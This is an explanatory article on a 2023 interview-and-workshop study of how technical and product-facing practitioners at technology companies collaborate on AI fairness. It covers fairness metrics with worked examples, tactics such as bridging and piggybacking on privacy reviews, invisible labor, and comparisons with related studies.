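# How Industry Teams Work Together on AI Fairness: The 2023 Study by Deng, Eslami and Co-authors

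## What did the study set out to learn, and from whom?

AI fairness concerns whether an AI system treats or affects groups of people unjustly differently. It also covers the work of finding and reducing such differences. The question arises when a hiring model passes over qualified women, or when a face recognition system fails more often on people with dark skin. Inside a technology company, the work calls for two kinds of knowledge. Teams have to compute how a model behaves for each group and judge whether a gap is meaningful, which is mostly the expertise of people in technical roles: data scientists, machine learning engineers, software engineers and research scientists. They also have to know who uses the product, for what purpose, and how a mistake would harm those users, which is the expertise of people in user- and product-facing roles: user experience (UX) researchers and designers,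 and product managers.

The industry calls work between people in such different jobs cross-functional collaboration. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied how people collaborate this way on fairness. They interviewed and held workshops with 23 people who work on AI products at 17 companies. They presented the results in Chicago in June 2023 at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

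### Harms and metrics

Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the guide to an open-source toolkit that began at Microsoft Research, distinguishes harms of allocation, where a system withholds a job or a loan, from harms of quality of service, where it works worse for some people than for others. Representational harm is a further kind, in which a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out. For example, a text generator does this kind of harm if it returns nothing when a user asks about female scientists of the 1800s, but there is no obvious error rate to compute. The toolkit's developers say that it is best suited to harms of allocation and quality of service, because these are the easiest to measure.

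Practitioners use fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare a model's outputs or errors across groups. Four terms recur in the study, and a model that picks job applicants for interviews can illustrate them. The definitions follow Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*.

- **False positive rate:** the share of unqualified applicants whom the model invites, or P(invited | unqualified).
- **False negative rate:** the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects, or P(rejected | qualified).
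- **Demographic parity:** the model invites the same share of each group, so P(invited | group A) = P(invited | group B).
- **Equalized odds:** the false positive rate is the same in both groups, and so is the false negative rate.

Demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply from group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 are. A model that invites 40 people from each group satisfies demographic parity. Suppose the 40 from group A are all qualified, while the 40 from group B are its 30 qualified applicants and 10 of its 70 unqualified ones. The model then violates equalized odds, because its false negative rate is one third in group A and zero in group B, and its false positive rate is zero in group A and one in seven in group B. A second model that invites exactly the qualified people makes no errors and so satisfies equalized odds,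 but it violates demographic parity because it invites 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

Which model is fairer depends on why group B has fewer people on record as qualified. If the records reflect biased past decisions, equalized odds compares the model's predictions with unreliable labels. If the records are accurate and the difference is not itself unjust, demographic parity may not measure anything useful. Fairlearn's developers conclude that no mathematical method can resolve the conflict, because it comes from different ideas of fairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) raises a similar problem with a very common check, comparing a model's performance across groups. It shows that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately represent an unequal population. A data scientist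 may therefore need help from a colleague who knows the applicants, even when every calculation is correct.

### What earlier studies had found

Research on how companies handle AI fairness was still fairly new in 2023. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. They found a gap between the problems product teams faced and the solutions researchers were proposing. Later studies traced these problems to particular points in the work.

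Fairness questions can arise before anyone picks a metric. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary of the company sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and it wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff took a good lead to be one that the dealer could finance. Few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the teams had too little data to predict this and used credit scores instead. They had scores for only about a tenth of the leads, in overlapping ranges. From market analysis and business lore, they believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so they defined a good lead as one with a score above 500. Each substitution changed who would count as a good lead,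 and according to Passi and Barocas, staff rarely make such choices with ethical questions in mind. The models did little better than chance near the threshold, and the company halted the project, so the case does not show harm to borrowers.

Choosing a metric is a second difficulty. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three companies who were planning to measure their systems' performance separately for each demographic group. One team built a text prediction feature and usually judged it by how often users accepted a suggestion, which one team member thought was a poor measure of harm. A fraud detection team let its paying customer define the best metric, and the people whose transactions the system might wrongly flag took no part in the discussion. The 2023 paper summarizes this research as showing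 that practitioners often defaulted to their existing metrics. That is a little stronger than the original finding, since some teams did so but most had no standard metric and needed long discussions to choose one.

Practitioners have difficulty even with software made for fairness work. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners think aloud as they tried two toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, on a model for deciding which pupils should get extra tutoring. Seven tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex, which can make outcomes more unequal, and none of them considered that other features might stand in for the missing one. Five participants reformulated their problem because the toolkits better supported a different type of model. Several wanted to consult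 education or legal experts before modeling, and they wanted visual displays to help them explain the results to colleagues outside engineering.

The 2023 study says that teams often left out people with relevant domain, legal, policy or lived expertise, citing *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?* (Zhang, Muller and Wang, 2020). That survey of 183 IBM employees found that teams treated the checking of bias "largely as a technical matter", with very little involvement from managers or from the people who communicate results. But it supports the 2023 claim only loosely, since domain experts did take part in bias work at IBM. The survey could also hardly show that legal or policy staff were missing, because none of its five job categories was specifically for them. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) better supports the claim that companies give people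 little reason to join in. In its 26 interviews, the problems people most commonly described were missing accountability, misaligned incentives and decisions that only reacted to outside pressure.

By 2023, the barriers were well documented, but Deng and colleagues saw that much less was known about what practitioners do when they run into them. They set out to learn how people in different jobs cope and where better support might help. The barriers have not gone away. An interview study from late 2025, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, still found practitioners defining and measuring fairness inconsistently.

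### The authors

Wesley Hanwen Deng, Nur Yildirim, Monica Chang, Motahhare Eslami and Kenneth Holstein were at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Michael Madaio was at Google Research and had begun the work at Microsoft Research. Eslami, Holstein and others had earlier studied how ordinary users detect harmful behavior in algorithms. Deng, Holstein and Madaio had each led one of the studies described above.

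### Interviews, then workshops

The first stage consisted of 17 individual interviews, each about an hour long, with people from 12 organizations. The authors used directed storytelling, in which the interviewer asks participants to describe their own experience and guides them with follow-up questions. They first asked which tools and documents the participant used to work with people in other roles on fairness. They then asked about disagreements between people of different backgrounds, and finally about what the team had tried and how well it had worked.

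For the second stage, the authors ran five workshops with 12 people, six of whom they had already interviewed. The first two workshops began with a discussion of preliminary findings from the interviews, followed by the "speed boat" exercise, which is common in design workshops. The group picked an obstacle from the interviews and imagined being in a boat trying to get past it. Participants named their goals, the tailwinds that helped them and the headwinds that held them back, including features of their own companies.

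After two rounds, the researchers changed the format because they had noticed that participants particularly needed room to explore what good collaboration would look like. They turned to journey mapping, a UX technique that lays out who deals with whom over time and helps people move from the present state to an ideal one. Before the session, each participant watched a short tutorial and mapped the phases of AI development on their team. For each phase, they noted the fairness work they did, who was involved and who should be, what materials they had or wanted, and what went well or badly. In the workshop, participants spent half an hour presenting their maps to one another and another half hour building an "ideal" map together. The researchers used the maps to prompt specific discussion and did not treat them as results.

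All this produced about 23 hours of audio. The researchers transcribed it and used inductive thematic analysis, which draws categories from the transcripts rather than from a prior theory. All six authors began by attaching short descriptive labels, or codes, to passages in a subset of the transcripts. Once the team had agreed on the form and level of detail of the codes, two authors independently coded everything and settled major disagreements by discussion. Four then grouped the codes into progressively broader themes. For example, one lower-level theme was that participants used measurable metrics to convey the impact of fairness to developers. The team placed it under the main theme of "piggybacking", their word for attaching fairness work to something the company already supports. Other main themes were "bridging", or helping colleagues in other roles to understand and evaluate fairness,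 and the invisible labor that both piggybacking and bridging require.

### Who took part

The authors recruited participants through direct contacts at large technology companies, posts on LinkedIn and Twitter, and referrals from people who had already joined. They paid $35 an hour, promised anonymity and let participants skip any question, but they still lost many candidates. Twenty-five people filled in the screening form for the interviews, 18 qualified and took part, and 17 completed the interview. The authors invited all 17 to a workshop, and six came. A second call, for new workshop participants, drew 42 responses; 19 of these people answered the scheduling email, and six attended. The authors suspect that the sensitivity of the topic put people off. It was also hard to find a time that suited employees of several companies.

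| Characteristic | Breakdown |
|---|---|
| Role (23 people) | 6 data scientists, 6 UX practitioners, 3 product managers, 2 machine learning engineers, 2 software engineers, 2 research scientists, 2 subject matter experts |
| Gender (23 people) | 15 men, 7 women, 1 non-binary person |
| Country (23 people) | 15 in the US, 2 in India, 2 in Sweden, 1 each in Australia, France, the Netherlands and Mexico |
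| Employees (17 companies) | 25,000 or more: 9; 5,000–24,999: 2; 1,000–4,999: 3; 250–999: 0; 50–249: 1; 10–49: 2 |

Twelve participants held technical roles and nine held user- or product-facing ones. This balance is a strength because the findings don't rely on one group's impressions of the other. But the listed participants include no lawyers or policy staff, two of the groups that the authors describe as often left out of fairness work.

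### What the design can and cannot show

Interviews like these are good for discovering that a practice exists and how it works from the inside. When people at unconnected companies describe similar tactics, it is reasonable to think the tactics are not unique to one firm. The interviews don't show how common the tactics are, and the authors do not claim that their findings generalize. Everyone in the sample had already worked on fairness with people in other roles. The authors did not seek out colleagues who had stayed away from such work, so when a participant describes a teammate as indifferent or hard to persuade, the teammate's side is usually missing.

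The participants also came from a narrow range of settings. Most worked at large companies, 19 of the 23 were in the US or Europe, and the authors relied on their own professional networks to recruit them. The authors would like others to fill the gaps by studying nonprofits and government agencies, people in sales and marketing, and members of the public.

The workshops provide weaker evidence than the interviews. Subtracting seventeen one-hour interviews from the total audio leaves roughly six hours for all five workshops, and each workshop had only two or three participants. In the first two workshops, participants commented on findings drawn partly from their own interviews, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

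The most important limitation for a study of collaboration is probably that the researchers did not watch any teams collaborate. Passi and Barocas could follow a definition as it changed from one meeting to the next, and Madaio and colleagues brought members of the same team together in video workshops. The 2023 study relies on people's own accounts of what they did and how it went. If a product manager reports that a meeting brought engineers and designers into agreement, that is evidence of how the meeting looked to that manager. The researchers also did not test whether products treated any group better afterwards.

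## How do people in different roles reach a shared view of fairness?

The practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed said that people in different jobs looked for unfairness in different places. People in technical roles mostly examined a model's outputs, which the paper calls model-focused evaluation. One software engineer said that such colleagues did this "without thinking about how [these models] interact with real customers". People in user- and product-facing roles paid more attention to the biases and harms that users perceive, which is called user-focused evaluation. They knew more about what worried customers, but often could not turn this into a test that an engineer could run.

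The table gives examples for five of the seven roles in the study. Each participant's label combines a role and a number, so UX5 is the fifth UX practitioner.

| Role | What they tended to look at | What some of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists (6) | Model outputs and fairness metrics | DS5 built a glossary of metrics with UX researchers; DS6 wrote a guidebook |
| Machine learning engineers (2) | Model outputs | MLE1 wrote a crash course on fairness |
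| Software engineers (2) | Model outputs | SWE1 discussed fairness analyses with customer service managers |
| UX practitioners (6) | Harms that users perceive | UX1 and UX4 ran design workshops; UX5 ran joint evaluation sessions |
| Product managers (3) | Customers' concerns and product requirements | PM1 ran joint evaluation meetings and annotated company guidelines |

The table covers only two to six people in each role, so it can't show how data scientists or product managers behave in general. A few participants also account for much of the evidence. UX5 alone supplies examples of three of the four kinds of bridging described below. People who know the customers also don't necessarily know everyone a product affects. PM2 spoke of the concerns of "shareholders and customers", and the authors warn that companies may put such groups ahead of the marginalized communities that an AI system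 could harm most.

Other research suggests that the division is common. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. They found that technical staff often lacked training in explaining the results of a fairness audit to designers and managers, while people from design, law and ethics struggled to turn principles into guidance that engineers could use. UX researchers and product managers also often underestimated the resources that fairness testing needs. The 2023 study is one of the 161, so the evidence partly overlaps, but the reviewers cite several other interview studies with similar findings.

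The review also found that UX researchers increasingly take part in fairness testing, so the division may be weakening, but it still exists. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, 11 of 26 participants reported that ordinary performance metrics served as a proxy for fairness.

### What each kind of evaluation can miss

A team might need both kinds of evaluation. Suppose a social media company uses a filter to block abusive posts. Its data scientists test the filter on 1,000 harmless posts from each of two groups, and it wrongly blocks 50 from group A and 100 from group B. The false positive rates are therefore 5% and 10%. A harmless post from group B is twice as likely to be blocked, which is a good reason to investigate, but the team cannot tell from the rates which posts the filter blocked or what the people who wrote them lost.

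A UX researcher then interviews people in group B whose posts disappeared. Many had quoted insults they received while describing harassment, and the filter misclassified their posts as abuse. The interviews explain the problem, but a dozen of them can't establish how common it is.

Suppose the engineers now retrain the filter until it wrongly blocks 50 of the 1,000 posts from each group. The overall rates are equal, but the team also sorts the posts by topic:

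| Harmless posts (invented numbers) | Wrongly blocked in group A | Wrongly blocked in group B |
|---|---|---|
| About harassment | 4 of 80 (5%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| About anything else | 46 of 920 (5%) | 10 of 920 (about 1%) |
| All posts | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

Someone in group B who reports harassment still has a 50% chance of having the post removed. Group B's overall error rate doesn't show this because the filter makes very few errors on the group's other posts. The data scientists could have found the gap without interviews, but they would have needed a reason to sort the posts by this particular topic.

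Even with equal false positive rates on every topic, the filter could still harm people. A person who loses a call for help is worse off than one who loses a joke, but both count as one error in the false positive rate. The rate also excludes abuse that the filter fails to block. If the engineers made the filter more lenient to fix the problem, people in group B might keep their posts but receive more abuse. Deciding how much of one harm to accept to reduce the other takes a judgment about people's lives as well as a measurement.

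### Aligning evaluations

PM1 tried to bring the two kinds of evaluation together by turning some regular all-hands meetings, which the team had used to report on progress, into "co-evaluation meetings" about fairness. The whole team carried out a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and what would happen in each case. They looked at false positive and false negative rates for the product's actual uses. For every step in building the model, the product team supplied a fairness requirement and the engineers supplied a specific guideline for implementing it.

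For the invented filter, the product team might require that people in both groups can report harassment without losing their posts. To help check this, the engineers' guideline might be to measure the false positive rate on such posts every time they retrain the model.

UX5 organized similar sessions but improvised more. While colleagues talked, UX5 sketched frameworks showing how their different evaluations connected, and shared the sketches on the spot. According to UX5, people "finally understood each other's goals", began to use similar terms and suddenly started to collaborate.

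PM1's account is probably the most enthusiastic description of bridging in the study, and PM1 ran the sessions. It is more useful as a description of a procedure than as evidence of a result, because PM1 does not name a decision that changed because of the sessions. Colleagues who share a vocabulary may still disagree about what to build. Participants also said that the preference for numbers in AI development made this kind of bridging less effective.

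### Agreeing on what fairness means

Most participants said that people on their teams meant different things by fairness, which makes joint evaluation difficult. RS1, a research scientist, thought that disagreements over definitions would affect how people used fairness toolkits and "all the downstream collaborations". UX5's team had unproductive conversations because nobody connected the word to what it meant for their product's users. SME2, a subject matter expert, realized while preparing a journey map for the workshop that some coworkers did not know about representational harms. Such a team could work on reducing error rates without considering whether its product demeans anyone.

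UX1, who worked on image captioning and product recommendations, responded to this problem by running design workshops like those that designers hold with clients. Colleagues who worked on different parts of the product discussed what a fair recommendation system would be. Newcomers often did not know what to talk about when faced with such an open question, so UX4 brought in "ideation cards", a deck with a hundred questions about values and ethics in product design. The cards prompted people to imagine scenarios in which their product might treat someone unfairly. UX4 said they led to constructive debates about what fairness would mean for the different people the service might affect.

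Other participants (UX2, UX5 and PM2) hosted company-wide hackathons, a format that engineers already liked. There, engineers could examine their own ideas about fairness and hear those of other roles. UX2 said the hackathons often took place while a team was still formulating its problem. This timing is sensible because early choices like those Passi and Barocas observed are harder to reverse once a team has built a model around them.

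The evidence that these activities helped is weaker than for the co-evaluation sessions. In one of the study's workshops, two data scientists heard about UX5's hackathon and wanted to try something similar at their own organizations. Their interest suggests that the idea can appeal to technical staff, which matters if engineers tend to avoid the subject. But the study does not report what definition of fairness any team agreed on, or whether people still agreed when they went back to work.

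### Teaching colleagues

Discussion can't replace technical knowledge. Someone who doesn't know what a false positive rate is will have trouble judging whether the filter's 5% is reassuring. Four participants with strong technical backgrounds wrote educational materials for their colleagues. DS6's guidebook covered common fairness metrics, why to use certain methods of reducing bias, and the types of harm algorithms can cause.

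MLE1 worked at a small start-up that advised clients on responsible AI, and knew more about fairness than anyone else on its growing engineering team. Colleagues kept asking MLE1 about basic concepts and FAccT papers, so MLE1 used spare time to write a "free crash course" in accessible language. The company later made it standard onboarding material.

MLE1's report is the strongest evidence of success among the study's four kinds of bridging, because MLE1 described a lasting change in what the company did, while most other participants gave impressions of how colleagues had responded. The change doesn't show that new employees understood the material. MLE1's success may also be hard to repeat at a bank or a retailer, because a company that sells advice on responsible AI has an unusually strong reason to teach the subject.

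Without a colleague like MLE1, practitioners often have to teach themselves. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 people who had developed training or learning materials for *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (2024). Many practitioners searched company archives, research papers and social media, and worried about whether what they found was reliable. Some materials were hard to find without the right search terms. One educator pointed out that a newcomer might not know that the company now filed fairness under "responsible AI". A guidebook from a trusted colleague solves much of the problem of finding reliable material.

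It can also create a false sense of competence. The 2026 review describes practitioners who ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding which were appropriate, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A guide that lists metrics without explaining when each fits could encourage this.

### Making guidelines and metrics concrete

Participants repeatedly complained that public guidelines and tutorials on AI fairness were too abstract. DS6 said that technical colleagues struggled to work out which metrics or techniques suited a specific application. A general course would not necessarily help, because someone can know the definition of equalized odds without knowing whether it matters for a medical product.

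DS5 worked closely with UX researchers on a glossary that explained metrics such as equalized odds and demographic parity through real scenarios from their company's healthcare services. In a hypothetical entry about a system that selects patients for a follow-up appointment, a nurse or designer might read that demographic parity could leave sick people without an appointment if one group has more of the illness. The entry might add that equalized odds would, among other things, stop the system from missing sick people more often in one group than in the other. DS5 said such work made data scientists more aware of how a model might unintentionally harm users.

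Practitioners also translated fairness guidelines into terms that fit specific products. PM1 worked at a company with more than 25,000 employees and its own fairness guidelines. PM1 annotated those guidelines with concrete examples and with questions about what each one required of a given product, such as a sentiment analysis tool. UX5 wrote modules that connected guidelines to actual products. In a document for several AI teams, UX5 also drew on user research to list a system's direct users and the people it might affect who never use it. Including the second group partly addresses the concern that user-focused evaluation neglects people who aren't customers.

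Two data scientists in UX5's workshop agreed that the modules were extremely valuable. They worked elsewhere, so they were probably judging from UX5's description rather than from using the modules. Still, they were technical staff praising a UX practitioner's work, while most of the other evidence comes from people assessing their own efforts.

### The same problem in newsrooms

Research at news organizations can help show whether these difficulties are specific to fairness work at technology companies. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us*, interviewed 26 people at five leading Chinese news organizations: 17 journalists, six AI technologists and three data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from. Nine of the 26 also attended three workshops. The study was about collaboration on AI in general, but fairness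 came up.

One journalist asked a technologist, T3, for a tool to "enhance news fairness". T3 asked whether this meant equal representation or avoiding biased language, but got answers like "Just make sure it's fair" and had to guess. A journalist asked another technologist, T5, for a tool to reduce readers' selective exposure to news, and T5 built an algorithm that recommended more varied content. The journalist was disappointed because they had wanted readers to engage with different perspectives rather than see more random recommendations.

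Both cases closely match the 2023 finding that abstract ideas about fairness need translation before engineers can act on them. The newsrooms also had a similar split in evaluation, with technologists judging their tools by measures such as accuracy and speed, while journalists asked whether the output helped them do their jobs. Some technologists learned only through the study that journalists had never told them why the tools fell short. This is a small piece of evidence for joint evaluation that does not depend on an organizer praising their own meeting.

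However, Xiao and colleagues also found that misunderstandings continued even though newsrooms already offered lectures and workshops to create a shared understanding of AI. The researchers do not say whether the journalists in the failed projects had attended, so the training may not have reached them. Still, the finding casts doubt on whether a team can hold one general workshop and then divide up the work as before. The journalists and technologists suggested glossaries, much like DS5's, that define words such as "fairness" from both perspectives, and rough prototypes that journalists could try early on. Prototypes may work better for someone like T3's colleague, who could not define fairness but might well recognize an unfair result.

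In the 2023 study, UX practitioners and product managers at technology companies often had to win the attention of technical colleagues. In the newsroom study, journalists dominated decisions, and technologists often joined after the important choices had been made, although the journalists left most of the technical design to them. T5 hesitated to mention better solutions because of an "unspoken rule that journalists know best". A glossary won't help much if one side feels unable to disagree with the other. Across the two studies, it seems that whichever profession has more authority can neglect the other's knowledge.

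The three data annotators were even further from the discussion. They said they had never taken part in training, tool design meetings, or consultations about data problems. One did not know what the labeling was for. The 2023 study included no annotators. Their absence matters in the example of the invented filter, because someone has to decide which posts are harmless before anyone can compute a false positive rate. If annotators mistake a description of harassment for abuse, blocking it will count as correct, and the harm won't appear in the team's figures.

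The similarities lend some support to the 2023 findings, but the two studies are not fully independent. Eslami co-wrote both, and Xiao and colleagues modeled their workshops partly on the earlier ones. The setting is also unusual because journalists in China face political consequences for mistakes, which gives them a reason to keep control that a product manager in the US may not have.

### Learning from one another

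In *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) looked more closely at how colleagues teach each other. They held workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI, which includes fairness, in industry. These educators said people learn from each other as they work, especially when they reflect critically on a product's possible effects and when they jointly work out what a principle requires in practice. UX4's debates and PM1's annotated guidelines seem to be examples of these two activities, although Solyst and colleagues did not study those teams.

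They also found a significant gap between this kind of learning and how practitioners currently learn about responsible AI. The 2024 interviews by Madaio, Kapania and colleagues suggest that one reason is that existing materials tended to treat the subject as a matter of computation, or of using toolkits and following company procedures. Many interviewees wanted more help understanding how AI systems affect people.

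The 21 participants were educators, so they could say more about what they saw colleagues learn than about being taught. People who teach for a living may also overestimate how much others learn from discussion. Madaio was an author of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 studies, so their agreement is less surprising. But if the educators are right, a document like MLE1's crash course would be most useful when new employees read it and then work with colleagues in other roles to apply it to a product they are building.

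## How does fairness work get done without a mandate, and who bears the cost?

The bridging activities described above work only if colleagues take part. Some participants in the 2023 study worked at companies that offered few resources or rewards for fairness work, so they needed a way to involve people who had no particular reason to join in. They often piggybacked on processes or habits the company already supported.

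Deng and colleagues borrowed the term "piggyback" from research on environmental and social justice work inside companies. Brown and Larson (1998), in *Making business integration work*, wrote for environment, health and safety managers who had to get other departments to take these matters seriously. They advised managers to find allies with overlapping interests and to piggyback on programs the company already ran. Drawing on sociology and political science, they also suggested looking for political opportunities, structures that could mobilize people, and ways of framing the work that would appeal to others. These managers had a recognized function and a job title, whereas many participants in the 2023 study were going beyond their job descriptions.

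### Adding questions to a privacy review

DS3, a data scientist, developed checklists to help product teams consider whether their AI features contained racial biases that might harm users. The company refused several times to adopt them. But its leaders and staff cared a great deal about privacy, and every product team already had to complete the privacy team's ten-question "privacy impact assessment" before launching an AI feature or product. One of DS3's teammates suggested using the assessment, so DS3 formed an alliance with the privacy team, and they added questions about fairness in machine learning. Because the form was already mandatory, nobody had to persuade product teams to answer. More and more people from other teams then contacted DS3's team to say they wanted to work on fairness too.

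Privacy reviews are convenient to build on partly because the law supports them. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) compares these reviews to the data protection impact assessments that EU law requires when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk. The EU's AI Act also requires fundamental rights impact assessments, which could eventually give questions about discrimination their own process.

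PM1 took smaller steps and would "always start by adding little things" to existing privacy practice. PM1 said that changing how people develop software is always difficult, and that it is harder for responsible AI because someone has to explain why the change matters. Privacy practice needed no such explanation. UX4 and SME1 also used privacy procedures, but the study doesn't describe how.

All four of these participants worked at companies with more than 25,000 employees. Deng, Eslami and co-authors suggest that smaller companies may have less established privacy processes to build on. That is plausible, but nine of the 17 companies in the sample were this large, so four people are too few to show that the tactic fails at smaller ones. MLE1's small start-up did build fairness into a routine when it added the crash course to its onboarding.

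### Giving engineers a number

Participants also took advantage of engineers' respect for numbers. PM1 scored features from 1 to 10 and gave low scores when the team showed no fairness analysis or model explanation. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," PM1 said. PM3 used a fairness toolkit to calculate figures such as demographic disparity, the gap between groups in how often a model selects people. These figures made it much easier to show data scientists what fairness work achieved. UX6, in the same workshop, agreed that scores worked well with data scientists.

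PM3's figure describes how a model treats groups, while a low score from PM1 means the team has not done its analysis. A team could presumably raise its score with an analysis that reveals a serious problem, but users benefit only if somebody then fixes it.

The people who used such numbers did not fully trust them. PM2 always showed engineers something quantitative, but called this a "trick to communicate" and doubted it was the best way to represent fairness. PM3 said the toolkit's numbers were often an inaccurate proxy for the harm a product might cause. In the earlier hiring example, for instance, the model that invites 40 people from each group has a demographic disparity of zero, even though it rejects qualified applicants only from group A. An engineer who saw only that number might conclude there was nothing to fix.

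Engineers may be less naive about this than their colleagues' tactics imply. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 technical practitioners at seven very large companies who built recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or job advertisements that each user sees. The practitioners acknowledged that their initial fairness metrics often missed problems, and in a typical project they wrote more than five new ones. Half had trouble reusing their company's older metrics because nobody had documented them properly. The interviews took place in 2022, so they describe much the same period as the 2023 study. They suggest that engineers who ask for numbers may still be open to hearing what those numbers miss.

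### Does piggybacking compromise fairness work?

DS3's experience is a good argument for the tactic. The company had turned down even a checklist, so a separate fairness review with its own staff was not a realistic alternative to a few questions on a privacy form. The form also reached every product team, including those that would never have signed up for a workshop.

Even so, DS3 and PM1 both wanted a stand-alone fairness assessment eventually, and DS3 worried that relying on the privacy team might not be sustainable. The 2023 study describes no case of such an arrangement breaking down, but a later study suggests how one could. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 practitioners at one large technology company about how their AI work affected people with disabilities. The researchers, who included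 Madaio, worked at the company. P12, a UX manager, found an accessibility expert on a related project who could help, then lost that contact to a reorganization and layoffs. P24, a product manager, had once been able to consult a central team of experts, but recently had found mostly self-service tools and templates. If DS3's allies on the privacy team left, the fairness questions might stay on the form with nobody to help people answer them.

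The form could also become a formality. The study does not report who read the answers to DS3's questions, or whether a worrying answer could delay a launch. Teams might also fill it in late, after making choices that are hard to undo, such as the credit score threshold in the car loan project. Deng and colleagues warn that quick results from piggybacking might be "performative". They cite Ari Waldman, who argues in *Industry Unbound* (2021) that technology companies are far from treating privacy as more than a matter of compliance. Fairness questions added to a weak privacy process would probably have the same weaknesses.

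Privacy and fairness can also conflict. Privacy reviewers generally want a team to hold as little personal data as possible, but a team that doesn't know its users' race can't directly compare error rates by race. In the accessibility study, a UX researcher, P9, wanted to study how internal IT support could better serve people who use assistive technology. The company's review processes for protecting participants and their personal data took so long that the team had moved on by the time approval came, and the research never happened. DS3 wanted people to explore the trade-offs between privacy and fairness openly, which is hard to do if fairness has to be presented as part of privacy.

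Deng, Eslami and their co-authors consider piggybacking valuable "only as a starting point". They draw on sustainability research, which holds that the tactic helps an idea survive in a company with few resources, but that practitioners have to reshape the company's culture for it to thrive. Their data support the claim about survival, since DS3's account shows that piggybacking can start fairness work where direct requests have failed. The claim about culture rests on participants' hopes and the earlier research, because no participant described a company where piggybacking led to a stand-alone process or a new culture, and the researchers did not follow any company over time.

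P12's story comes closer to showing how unassigned work becomes a formal role. A new AI product team had nobody assigned to accessibility, and its requirements document did not mention it. P12 added the company's mandatory accessibility standards to the document, got another team to help with testing, and kept reminding colleagues for six months. Management eventually created a formal role. P12 thought people were simply "tired of me banging on about accessibility all the time". But P12 could also point to an existing company rule, while DS3 had no such rule to cite when proposing the checklists.

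A separate fairness process may not be the right goal. Brown and Larson wanted environmental work to spread into everyone's job, so they saw integration as a success. All 11 engineers interviewed by Yan and colleagues worked at companies with a team dedicated to fairness, but it typically joined a project only after they had begun testing the model on real users. Most of the engineers said they could decide whether to act on its feedback. The legal team was involved from the start, when engineers asked for data, and one engineer described its refusal as "a clear 'no'". Yan and colleagues did not interview anyone from the legal or fairness teams, so this is only the engineers' view. Their accounts suggest that a few fairness questions could have more influence than a fairness team if the questions come early and the people who review the answers can stop a project.

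### The work that colleagues do not see

Bridging and piggybacking take time, and participants in the 2023 study said colleagues and managers often didn't notice the time they spent. MLE1 found it extremely time-consuming to keep the crash course up to date with new research, and sometimes made several rounds of major changes in one week. DS5 said teams did not understand how much work fairness took. The work was "not quite as simple as pulling from a table and doing a statistical analysis", because someone had to think carefully about which analysis to do and how the system would affect people.

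Deng and colleagues connect this to the idea of invisible work. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) argued that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see it through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators change with the context. In MLE1's case, the finished course was visible, and the company valued it enough to give it to new employees. The work of updating it was harder to see, because an updated course looks much like one that never needed updating. Deng and colleagues add that simplifying fairness for other roles can hide the effort behind the explanation, so the people who explain it best may get the least credit.

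Colleagues who don't see fairness work may also think it is finished. When UX5 scheduled another design workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether the team had already done that and got the answer. Another workshop may well be worthwhile, because a product's users and purposes change. But SME2 complained of teams that discussed fairness "almost like an empty gesture at the beginning of each season". The data scientist's question was fair if nobody could name a decision that the previous workshop had changed.

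Most of the participants' organizations did not count fairness work in annual employee reviews, so it fell to a few motivated people. MLE2 felt responsible for "holding the entire team accountable". RS2 said engineers and data scientists walked out of meetings, leaving RS2 to turn the discussion into principles and practices. MLE1 was frustrated by colleagues who avoided responsibility for fairness, but as a woman of color she often felt uncomfortable lecturing them on why it should be a priority.

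The study does not explain her discomfort further. It reports participants' gender but not their race, so it can't show whether people of color did more of this work than others. Moharana and colleagues found a partial parallel in their accessibility study, where several participants worked outside their official roles to make AI products more inclusive. They did much of this work in an informal program that recruited members of different identity groups to test models for problems affecting those groups. A group for disabled employees also collected feedback on products and lobbied for accessibility goals. This work gives a company knowledge that its product teams lack, but it adds work for the people its products are most likely to harm.

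In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), several interviewees described "ethical fatigue" from arguing for fairness in organizations that prioritized performance and rapid innovation. One described it as "talking about values in a space that only measures output". This was a supplementary finding, and it doesn't show how common the problem is. But a company that relies on a few volunteers for its fairness work could lose most of that work when one or two of them give up.

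### Why others stay out of it

The 2023 study mostly leaves out the colleagues' side, but *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), a later study of product managers, provides some of it. Smith, Luka and co-authors interviewed 25 product managers in the US and surveyed 303 people in product management, about half of whom had the title of product manager. The study covered the responsible use of generative AI, which includes fairness but is broader.

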